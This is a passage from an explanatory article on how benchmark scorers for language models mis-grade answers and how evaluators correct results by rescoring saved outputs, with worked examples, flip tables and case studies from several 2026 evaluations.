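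Then the researchers read the replies. The prompt had asked the model to cite its source with a short marker in square brackets, and the parser kept that marker as part of the answer. Every reply marked wrong was the right answer followed by the marker. When the researchers deleted the marker and reran the parser, it marked all 800 replies correct. The model had omitted the marker more often when the conversation contained no wrong answer, which produced a difference in scores that looked exactly like the effect under study. The model lost these points by following the prompt, so even someone who thinks format is part of the task should count these replies as correct.

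The same study had milder cases. In one run, six of the twelve answers marked wrong gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students", but the list of accepted answers had only the bare number. In another, 23 replies from one model put the answer line in bold, which the parser didn't accept. Removing the bold raised the model's score from 12 to 14 out of 26 in one condition and from 9 to 11 in another, but didn't change the direction of any comparison. Pagadala and colleagues kept the strict verdicts and reported the corrected ones beside them.

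In the second study, the required format lowered one model's score and barely affected the others. *EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on recruitment tasks in Chinese. In one task, the model reads a résumé and a job description and returns JSON with an explanation and a verdict on whether the person fits. The parser could read 98% to 100% of the replies from 11 of the models, but only 298 of MiniMax-M3's 872 replies (34%), so MiniMax-M3 scored 27.2% on its verdicts. A simple text search found exactly one verdict in each of the 872 replies, and 611 of those verdicts (70.1%) were correct.

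The verdict makes up half of the task's overall score. Replacing 27.2% with 70.1% would raise MiniMax-M3's score from 36.3 to about 57.7. On this task, the model would move from a distant last place to above DeepSeek v4-Pro and roughly level with Kimi-2.6. Because this task is one of twelve, it would still come last on the whole benchmark, but only narrowly.

Both verdict scores are useful. A company whose software reads the JSON directly can use only the replies that parse, so it would get 27%. A company willing to add a one-line text search would get 70%. The gap shows that most of MiniMax-M3's failures here are formatting errors, which are easy to fix, rather than wrong verdicts.

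The third study changed which models reached a human jury. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gave models the problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The scorer matched a model's list of answers to the reference list by position, so one extra line at the top shifted all the later answers and could make them count as wrong.

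The researchers wrote a light repair step that removes things like item labels and unpacks lists written on one line, but can't fill in an empty answer. They tuned it on an older set of problems, so they are less likely to have fitted it to the results they wanted. The automatic scores in this table combine exact matches with partial credit for shared letters. The jury, which graded only some of the systems, also gave points for explanations.

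| Model | Before repair | After repair | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3 | 23.2 | |

Repair raised scores by up to about 14 points. It also moved Gemini 3.6 Flash from third place to second, ahead of GPT 5.6 Sol. The researchers sent the top two of these models to the jury, so without repair they would have sent GPT 5.6 Sol instead of Gemini. The jury gave Gemini a score worth a silver medal. Sánchez and colleagues write that repair never lowers a score, but Gemma lost 0.1 points.

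The jury's marks for the two leading models are closer to the repaired scores than to the original ones. This comparison doesn't test the repair alone, because the jury also graded explanations. The jury was also much harsher than the automatic scorer on weak systems, and gave a combination of mid-size open models 20.3 where the repaired score was 33.5.

A separate contest for small models showed how strict scoring can change what people build. Thirty-three teams had the model reason step by step, but this lowered their scores by an average of 1.6 points. None of the ten best entries used it, and the leading teams worked on parsers instead. Reasoning used up part of the 30-minute time limit and made the answers harder to extract.

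### When strictness is right

Strict parsing is appropriate when another program will read the answer, or when the format is the skill being tested, as in an instruction-following benchmark. Graders are also right to refuse credit when a reply names several answers without choosing one, as the grader did in the cybersecurity audit.

In all these cases, the prompt has to state the rule plainly, and the parser has to accept every answer that follows it. The Open LLM Leaderboard did neither. Its models had to infer the closing sentence from examples, and some that wrote it still lost the point. The parser that kept the citation marker also rejected answers that followed the rule.

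Researchers who agree on this still disagree about which score should be the main one. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) keeps the strict result as the benchmark score and never replaces it with a recovered answer. It uses a lenient parser only afterwards, to estimate whether a failure was a wrong answer or a formatting problem. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) studies whether models decline to answer when every option is wrong. Its main results come from a parser that tolerates small variations around the answer, and it uses the strict parser to check how much the choice of parser affects them.

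That tolerant parser is a sensible compromise for short answers. It allows variation in the words that introduce the answer, but the answer itself must be one of the option letters or the word for abstaining. Most harmless variation is in the introductory words, so the parser can recover right answers without searching the reasoning for a match.

### Two scores and the truth between them

Reporting both scores looks like a way to settle the dispute, with the strict score as a minimum and the lenient one as a maximum. This works only under certain conditions. For any parser, with everything counted as a share of all answers,

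share right in any form = score + right answers missed − wrong answers credited

A strict score is a lower bound on accuracy if the parser misses at least as many correct answers as it wrongly credits, which is usually the case. A lenient score is an upper bound only if the parser wrongly credits at least as many answers as it misses, which can't be known without checking.

A lenient parser can score below a strict one, so its count can't be assumed to be the maximum number of correct answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same saved outputs. The strict rule, which reads what follows four hash signs, found 1,159 correct answers. A rule that takes the last number found 1,192. A looser set of patterns found only 720, 439 fewer than the strict rule, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working instead of the final answer.

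Lenient parsing can also lower a score when the strict score leaves out unreadable answers instead of counting them as wrong. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a strict JSON parser rejected 3,599 outputs from one model, more than half of the total, although 96.8% of the rejected outputs contained a valid true-or-false label. Accepting those labels raised accuracy on one group of claims from 47.8% to 72.6% but lowered it on another from 79.1% to 71.5%. The strict score must have left out the rejected outputs, because accepting more answers can't lower a score that already counts them as wrong. In the second group, the recovered answers were therefore less accurate than the ones the strict parser had accepted.

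Even when the true score lies between the strict and lenient ones, the range can be too wide to help. In the small training experiment, a strict parser gave 9.2% and a lenient one 38.4%, when 28% of the replies were right. Measuring the lenient parser's false positives narrows the range. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a study of text-to-SQL agents, did this by submitting some of its answers to a benchmark's official graders. They rejected 19 answers that the study's own lenient scorer had accepted, and accepted none that it had rejected. On the hard questions, these false positives had added 5.7 points to one set-up's score and 3.0 to another's, exaggerating the difference between them by 2.7 points.

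Without official graders, people can read the answers on which the two parsers disagree. In the example of 200 replies, the strict parser gives 45% and the lenient one 70%. Of the 50 replies on which they disagree, 30 are right and 20 are accidental matches. An evaluator who counts format as part of the task can report 45%, and one who doesn't can report 60%, but neither has reason to report 70%.

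## 2025 to 2026: finding and correcting the error by rescoring saved answers

Fixing a faulty scorer doesn't correct the results it has already produced. Evaluators can correct those results by rescoring, which means running the fixed scorer on saved predictions (the model's raw answers, stored with the questions and settings that produced them). The answers stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the scorer.

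A full correction has seven steps:

1. Save every answer as raw text, with the prompt, the model's settings and the scorer's version.
2. Test the scorer on answers known to be right, wrong, empty or filled with placeholder text.
3. Read a sample of the answers it passed, as well as some it failed.
4. Fix the scorer.
5. Rescore every system, including those whose scores looked plausible.
6. Publish a flip table, which counts the answers whose verdict changed, in each direction.
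7. Keep the old scores next to the new ones.

### Saving answers so that they can be scored again

The raw text of each answer matters most, because the original parser may have discarded what a better one needs. Evaluators also need the settings to tell whether an answer stopped at its length limit, which no scorer can repair, and the scorer's version to tell which results are comparable. If they rescore only the system whose results looked odd, they compare it with others whose scores still contain the old errors. Hugging Face therefore re-evaluated every model on its leaderboard when it changed its mathematics scorer.

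Several harnesses can rescore saved answers, including Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, Inspect's `--no-score` option collects answers without scoring them, and the command `inspect score` scores a saved log later, with the original scorer or a different one. By default, the command writes a new file with "-scored" in its name and adds the new scores alongside any existing ones. UK AISI's *inspect score* reference page also lists an option to overwrite existing scores, which would remove the data needed for a flip table.

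Other tools offer parts of the same procedure. lm-eval can store model responses in a database, through a setting listed on lm-evaluation-harness' *entry points* page. lmms-eval can generate outputs without scoring them and log them for later use, as its *User Guide* explains. Weave, a commercial tracking service, has a call that applies new scorers to an earlier run's predictions. Weights & Biases' *Rescore Evaluation* page specifies that the call returns a new run ID and preserves the original prediction IDs, so both sets of scores refer to the same answers.

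JoelNiklaus's change *Implemented the possibility to load predictions from details files* lets users of lighteval, Hugging Face's harness, load saved answers and continue the evaluation from there. If lighteval can't load any, it runs the model instead, so anyone rescoring should check that the answers are the old ones.

### Planting answers whose verdict is known

A scorer is a program, and evaluators can test it like one. For the invoice from Halden Paper with a total of 1,250 euros, a small test might look like this:

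```python
CASES = [
    ('{"supplier": "Halden Paper", "total": 1250}', 1),
    ('{"supplier": "Halden Paper", "total": 4471}', 0),
    ('{"supplier": "TODO", "total": 1}', 0),
    ('{}', 0),
    ('', 0),
]

for reply, expected in CASES:
    assert scorer(reply, REFERENCE) == expected
```

A scorer that checks only the format would pass the second reply, so the test would stop with an error. The last two cases are null responses, like the do-nothing agent that exposed the flaw in τ-bench's scoring. A correct answer written as a sentence is also worth adding, because the evaluator must then decide in advance whether format is part of the task.

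Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested a scorer this way for a study of AI code review. The systems under test report defects in a program, and the scorer decides whether each reported defect is real. Kwon had first scored by hand and counted six claims in four runs whose answers were empty. After rebuilding the scorer, Kwon gave it 12 real claims and 12 invented ones that were about as hard to judge as the systems' own. It accepted 11 of the real claims and rejected all the invented ones. Kwon reports no false rejections, so the scorer presumably reached no verdict on the twelfth real claim.

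The test mattered because the scorer had found no errors in 178 claims from one system, and a scorer that accepts every claim would give the same result. But the test used only 12 invented claims, so the share of such claims that the scorer can catch might be as low as 75%.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which a model has to apply written rules to a case. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, an agent must tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote their own replies to test the scorer. It gave full marks to replies with the right totals even when they left out or reversed the budget decision, but deducted credit for a wrong total, so it was checking only the totals.

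In a scheduling task from WorkArena++, the instructions allow at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the scorer allows 24. It passed a constructed schedule with a two-hour gap. These tests show that over-credit is possible, but not how often real agents have benefited from it, because no agent produced the replies or the schedule.

### Reading the passes

People usually open individual answers when a score looks too low, so they read the failures. Over-credit hides among the passes.

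In the 200-answer example, someone who read only the format check's 16 failures would find six right answers and conclude that the scorer was too strict. Reading ten random passes would correct that impression, because 66 of the 184 passes are wrong or empty, and a sample of ten has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 3% of passes were wrong, someone would have to read about 100 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

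Some repairs are designed so that they can only add credit. MedVision, a benchmark of measurements on medical images, originally counted an answer only if it appeared between two tags. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a second pass over about 496,000 saved responses, in which a language model searches for the answer anywhere in the response. The model isn't given the image or the correct answer. It must quote the passage that contains the answer, and a program then finds that quotation in the response and extracts the digits, so the model can't supply its own number.

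The share of responses with a readable answer rose from 77.0% to 89.7% for tumour measurements and from 73.8% to 90.1% for angles and distances. Llama-3.2-11B's share for tumour measurements rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. The newly readable responses now get a measurement score, though they may still be incorrect. MedVision keeps the published reports beside the new ones.

The new reader never changes an answer that the old parser had already found. This protects the published numbers, but it also keeps in the results any stray number that the old parser mistook for an answer.

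A repair by Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, has the same limit. They studied whether compressing a model changes how much ability it loses when its behaviour is steered, and measured that loss with GSM8K. Their parser missed correct answers that ended in a bare number, so they added a rule that accepts such a number when the existing rules find nothing. The new parser changed 1,644 verdicts across 45 sets of results, all from wrong to right. They approved each change after comparing the original text, the rescored text and the reference answer side by side.

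The correction restored a run of Llama 3.1 8B that the analysis had excluded because the old parser couldn't read some of its correct answers. No answer lost credit, but this was almost guaranteed because the new rule applies only where the old ones found nothing. The review is good evidence that the 1,644 new successes are real, but it doesn't test the answers that the old parser had accepted.

Bhandari and Wade also published a dated list of every change to their plan. They adopted the new parser for later data in mid-July 2026 and applied it to the 45 older sets on 14 August. Without the dates, a reader couldn't tell that for a month the two groups of results came from different parsers.

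### The flip table

With both scorers at hand, the table takes a few lines of code:

```python
from collections import Counter

flips = Counter((old_scorer(a), new_scorer(a)) for a in saved_answers)
removed = flips[(1, 0)]
added = flips[(0, 1)]
```

Suppose the evaluator rescores the 200 answers, replacing the format check with one of two scorers. The strict scorer requires the right content in the right format, while the content scorer accepts the right content in any form.

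| New scorer | Successes removed | Successes added | Verdicts unchanged | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 66 | 0 | 134 | 59% |
| Content | 66 | 6 | 128 | 62% |

Both replace a score of 92%. The content scorer changes 72 verdicts, 12 of which cancel out in the total. In a worse case, a new scorer could remove 20 successes and add 20 others, and a reader who saw only the unchanged total would think nothing had been wrong.

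The largest correction among the 2026 cases is from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. One task, based on a set of tax cases called SARA, has 96 questions that each ask for the tax owed. The scorer deletes every decimal point from the reply, perhaps to get rid of full stops, and then reads a whole number p. It accepts the answer if

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

where r is the reference answer. In one case r was $259,487 and a model replied $259,487.13. The scorer read 25,948,713, about a hundred times too much, and rejected the reply. A harness that had saved only the extracted number could not have repaired this, because nothing in 25948713 shows where the decimal point was.

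The formula also mishandles references of zero, which four of the 96 questions have. The 0.1 prevents a division by zero, but the correct answer, 0, then fails, and only amounts between 9 and 11 cents pass.

Xiao and Cai fixed the two faults one after the other and rescored the same replies from three models:

| Model | Accepted originally | Decimal point kept | Zero also fixed | Added | Removed |
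|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 87 | 91 | 83 | 0 |
| GPT6 Luna | 9 | 83 | 87 | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 84 | 88 | 80 | 0 |

Scores rose from under 10% to over 90%, and GPT6 Luna went from first place to last. However, a difference of a few answers out of 96 is too small to rank models by.

This fault could also have given false credit. If a model had wrongly answered $2,594.87, the old scorer would have parsed it as 259487 and marked it correct. The zeros in the "Removed" column show that no reply gained a point that way. The corrected scorer keeps the original, generous tolerance, so an answer to the $259,487 question can be almost $26,000 off and still pass. Keeping that tolerance was right for this purpose because the table then shows only the effect of the two repairs.

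Flip tables can also show what happens when evaluators correct the answer key. In RuleArena Tax, taxpayers must enter zero on one line of the tax form if a subtraction gives zero or less, but the program that computed the reference answers omitted this rule. Restoring it changed 27 of 300 references. GPT6 Luna gained 20 successes and Gemma 25, with no losses. Haiku gained 16 and lost one. The lost success had been over-credit, because the reply had reached the wrong reference through errors that cancelled out. Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to four.

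Rescoring can also confirm the original verdicts. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, Huang and Liu (2026) extended their parser mid-study to read ratios and numbers with grouped digits. They later ran the final version on all 804 outputs, and every verdict matched the one on file. The parser change therefore did not make the verdicts recorded before it inconsistent with those recorded after it.

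It doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, since two versions of a parser can share a fault. Huang and Liu also gave the scorer 248 correct expressions, some of them rewritten by a program, and it accepted 247. They note that this doesn't test for false acceptance, which would require giving the scorer wrong answers.

### Errors in the denominator

A scorer can grade every answer correctly and still report a wrong percentage if it divides by the wrong number. The official scorer for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, averages only over questions that have a prediction, so a missing answer doesn't lower the score as a wrong one would. In Xiao and Cai's set-up, models had to reply in JSON, and some replies were invalid and left no prediction. The table shows the scores before and after Xiao and Cai counted missing predictions as zero.

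| Model | Questions scored, of 285 | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 285 | 58.63% | 58.63% |
| GPT6 Luna | 261 | 52.34% | 47.93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 232 | 58.02% | 47.23% |

Gemma gave no answer to 53 questions, yet the original scorer placed it level with Haiku. After the correction, it scores 11 points below Haiku and slightly below GPT6 Luna. Complete prediction files get the same score before and after the correction. These include eight that an earlier study had published, so there is no sign that the error distorted those results.

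In Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, denominators account for half of the scoring errors. Lee built a benchmark for agents that answer business questions from a database. For about half of the tasks the right response is to ask for clarification, decline or refuse. Lee found six defects in the scorer over the life of the project, four of them after reporting results internally, and published them all:

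| What was wrong | Before | After | Changed a main measure of behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success rate | wrong answers divided by all tasks | wrong answers divided by answers given | yes |
| Comparison of results | column names had to match | names ignored, number of columns still checked | yes |
| Credit for a clarifying question | any shared word counted | the word must belong to one interpretation only | no |
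| Cost of running a query | measured again at every rescore | measured once and stored | no |
| Cost per correct answer | total cost divided by all correct behaviour, including refusals | cost of answerable tasks divided by correct answers | no |
| Calibration error | averaged over all tasks | averaged over answers given | no |

The first, fifth and last rows are denominator errors. Lee says each was a plausible reading of a vaguely named measure, and each materially changed its figure.

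In the published results, Lee's agent gave 37 answers on the 80 test tasks, 13 of them wrong. A larger model without the agent's rules gave 65 answers, 49 of them wrong.

| | Wrong, of all 80 tasks | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's agent | 16% | 35% |
| Larger model | 61% | 75% |

The agent's error rate is almost four times lower than the larger model's when wrong answers are divided by all tasks, and about half the larger model's when they are divided by answers given. Both rates are legitimate. The first is the chance that a question leads to a wrong answer, and the second is the chance that an answer the agent gives is wrong. The old scorer reported the first rate under the second's name, which made an agent that often declines to answer look better than it should. Lee now reports both under separate names and has kept the old rule for clarifying questions under a new name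 so that older figures still make sense.

The repository holds the raw outputs of all six systems, and one command recomputes every table from them without calling a model. The old scorer timed the queries again at every rescore, so the times reported in the query-cost row depended on how busy the computer was. Rescoring tools should use stored measurements instead.

Some omissions from the denominator are deliberate. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect counts an empty reply or one in the wrong format as a failure, but leaves an answer out of the denominator if the scoring code crashes or a model grader returns an unreadable verdict. In the page's example of four answers, one is right, one is wrong, one is lost to a scoring error and one to an unreadable verdict, so Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. The true figure could be from 1/4 to 3/4, depending on whether the two lost answers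 were right.

This rule is fair, since a grader failure isn't the model's error, but it biases the score if graders fail more often on certain kinds of answer. Inspect reports how many answers it left unscored, but that count can miss some when a model attempts each question several times. If one of two attempts is right and the grader fails on the other, Inspect by default averages the question to 1.0 and doesn't count it as unscored. The records of the individual attempts still show the failure.

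### Correcting the total by formula

If nobody saved the answers, it may still be possible to correct the total. Let p be the true share of right answers and q the share that the scorer passed. The scorer's sensitivity s is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity t is the share of wrong or empty answers that it rejects. The passes consist of right answers that it accepted and wrong ones that it let through:

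q = s·p + (1 − t)·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In the 200-answer example, the format check passed 118 of the 124 right answers and rejected 10 of the 76 wrong or empty ones. So s is 118/124, or 0.952, t is 10/76, or 0.132, and q is 0.92. The formula gives 0.0516/0.0832, or 0.62, which matches the true share of right answers, 124/200.

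The corrected score had to be right, because all three inputs came from the same 200 answers. The correction would usually be used on another run, where dividing by 0.083 turns a one-point error in q into a 12-point error in the estimate. On 200 new answers, chance alone gives q a standard error of about 1.9 points, which becomes 23 points in the corrected score. The uncertainty in s and t raises this to about 32 points, which makes an estimate of 62% almost uninformative about the model.

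The formula works well when the scorer can separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Case Law*, the study of legal question answering, the model grader accepted 85% of the right answers and rejected 97% of the wrong ones. The formula's denominator is therefore 0.82, so a one-point error in q moves the estimate by only 1.2 points. The formula corrects the grader's score from 62.1% to 72.0%, which matches the score based on human verdicts.

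A format check's sensitivity and specificity depend on how well the model under test follows the format, so values measured on one model don't carry over to another. If the provider enforces a schema and every answer is valid, the check passes everything. Sensitivity s is then 1, specificity t is 0, and the formula divides by zero. The check's verdicts then contain no information about correctness, so evaluators have to replace the check.

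When the answers still exist, reading some of them gives a better estimate than the formula. Suppose someone reads 60 of the 184 passes and all 16 failures. On average they will find that 64.1% of the passes and 37.5% of the failures are right:

0.92 × 0.641 + 0.08 × 0.375 = 0.62

The standard error is about 5 points instead of 32 because this calculation doesn't divide by a small number. The calculation still corrects only the total for one system. Comparing several systems or identifying which answers are wrong requires a scorer that checks the content.

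### Searching for faulty questions by statistics

Reading answers is slow, so it helps to know which questions to read first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks for questions where the pattern of success across many models makes no sense.

They start with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Anyone who sums up a model by its average score assumes that the benchmark measures one ability. Truong and colleagues show that if the total score captures everything the answers reveal about that ability, the chance that model i gets question j right must have the form

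P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model from educational testing. On every question, the chance of success rises with ability. Models that do well on one question should therefore tend to do well on any other, and no two questions should have a negative correlation across models. If a question correlates weakly or negatively with the rest, strong models are failing it and weak ones passing it, and something may be wrong with the question, its answer key or the scorer.

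One GSM8K question asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The answer is $7. The scorer marked replies of $7.00 wrong, although they used the same notation as the question.

The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They flagged the 50 most suspicious questions per benchmark and had people, most of them specialists in the subject, check the questions. On the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) mistakenly presents that figure as the result across all nine.

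To save more time, Truong and colleagues had a language model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with the answer key and some models' replies, and compared its judgments with human inspection. About 30 of the questions were invalid. Grading was at fault in 93.3% of those, or about 28, which leaves about one ambiguous question and one wrong answer key. When the language model called a question invalid, people agreed 98% of the time. That figure doesn't account for invalid questions the model missed. It also applies to one harness's scoring of GSM8K, which the paper describes as having severe grading problems.

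The method finds some kinds of over-credit better than others. If a lenient parser credits stray numbers and weak models write more of them, the question will stand out. But if a scorer passes every model on a question, the scores have no variation to correlate, and the question just looks easy. FieldWorkArena's scorer would have passed every model on every question, so the statistics can't replace a test with null responses.

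The statistics also need many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. They may wrongly flag a sound question if it tests a different skill from the others. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that the reaction from benchmark organisations had been "mixed", because most accept the need for better measurement but are reluctant to commit to continuous maintenance.

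### What rescoring cannot repair

Rescoring cannot recover an answer that the model never wrote. In a preliminary test, Huang and Liu limited a small model to 32 tokens per reply and gave it an instruction that allowed it to continue its derivation. None of the 390 replies contained a valid final answer, so no parser could have found one. They then changed the prompt to ask for a single line with only the answer, and generated new replies. All 390 had the right format, and 389 were readable mathematics.

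Faults in the prompt affect what the model writes, so correcting them also requires new answers. OpenExempt, the bankruptcy benchmark, gives the model intermediate amounts as solved steps, and some of these conflict with the benchmark's own notes. Xiao and Cai ran an adapted version of the task on 69 cases. Haiku 5.5 was right on 50 with the original amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and all 69 with no amounts. Rescoring the first set of answers could not have produced the last two figures.

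A better scorer can't make up for a wrong reference answer either. Somebody has to correct the reference first, as in RuleArena Tax, and the saved replies are then usable again because the question hasn't changed. Sometimes no correction is available. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if an agent's actions broke a policy, and its test set has 60 groups of records with identical text but conflicting labels. The conflict alone doesn't show which labels are wrong, and a model that gives the same answer to the same text must contradict at least 61 of the 11,545 labels.

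### A scorer tuned on the answers it judges

People who repair a scorer usually do so while looking at the answers it will score, and they often have a stake in the result. Yuan (2026) is unusually open about this in *Logical AI OS*, which tests a program that checks whether a model's answer meets explicit requests, such as a limit of 300 characters or a list of five points, and has the model revise the answer if it doesn't. A separate checker scores the final answers.

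Two language models audited 214 of the checker's verdicts and agreed on 87% of them. No person labelled these verdicts, though Yuan settled points of principle, for example that punctuation doesn't count towards length. Of 94 verdicts that an answer had broken a request about structure, one auditor judged only 30 to be right. In 49 the checker had made a mistake, such as not recognising a numbered list, and in 15 the program had misread the request. The auditors also looked at 60 verdicts that an answer had complied, and found no measurement error.

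On the 176 verdicts that could be scored, the old checker was right 114 times and the new one 173 times. But the same verdicts had guided the repair, and Yuan points out that the result isn't independent validation and that no separate test set exists. A further audit of 86 verdicts that the new checker had changed found another fault, which suggests that 173 out of 176 somewhat overstates its accuracy.

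Yuan then rescored the old answers with the new checker. The program still improved on the bare model in all six comparisons, but the gain fell from 58 to 88 answers out of 329 to only 34 to 66, mainly because the program had counted punctuation towards length, as the old checker did. After Yuan changed the program to count like the new checker and generated new answers, the gain was 52 to 92. A system's score can thus depend on whether its developer's conventions match the scorer's, and Yuan chose both here.

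One conclusion no longer held after rescoring. Under the old checker, revising only the faulty part of an answer beat rewriting the whole answer by 17 cases to 6 (p = 0.035). Under the new checker, the count was 15 to 6 (p = 0.078), which missed the threshold Yuan had set in advance, so Yuan downgraded the finding to "same direction, unstable significance".

Lee describes a similar conflict of interest, in which one person designed the databases, the tasks, the agent's rules, the labels and the scorer. Before the final test, Lee found five phrases in the agent's vocabulary that could only have come from the test questions. The phrases matched all 16 ambiguous questions. Lee removed them and disclosed the exposure, but admits that removing them can't undo design decisions made with knowledge of the test.

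A developer can reduce the risk by finishing the scorer before seeing any results, as Kwon did. If the answers already exist, the developer can use half of them to repair the scorer, freeze it, and have someone with no stake in the result check its scores on the other half.
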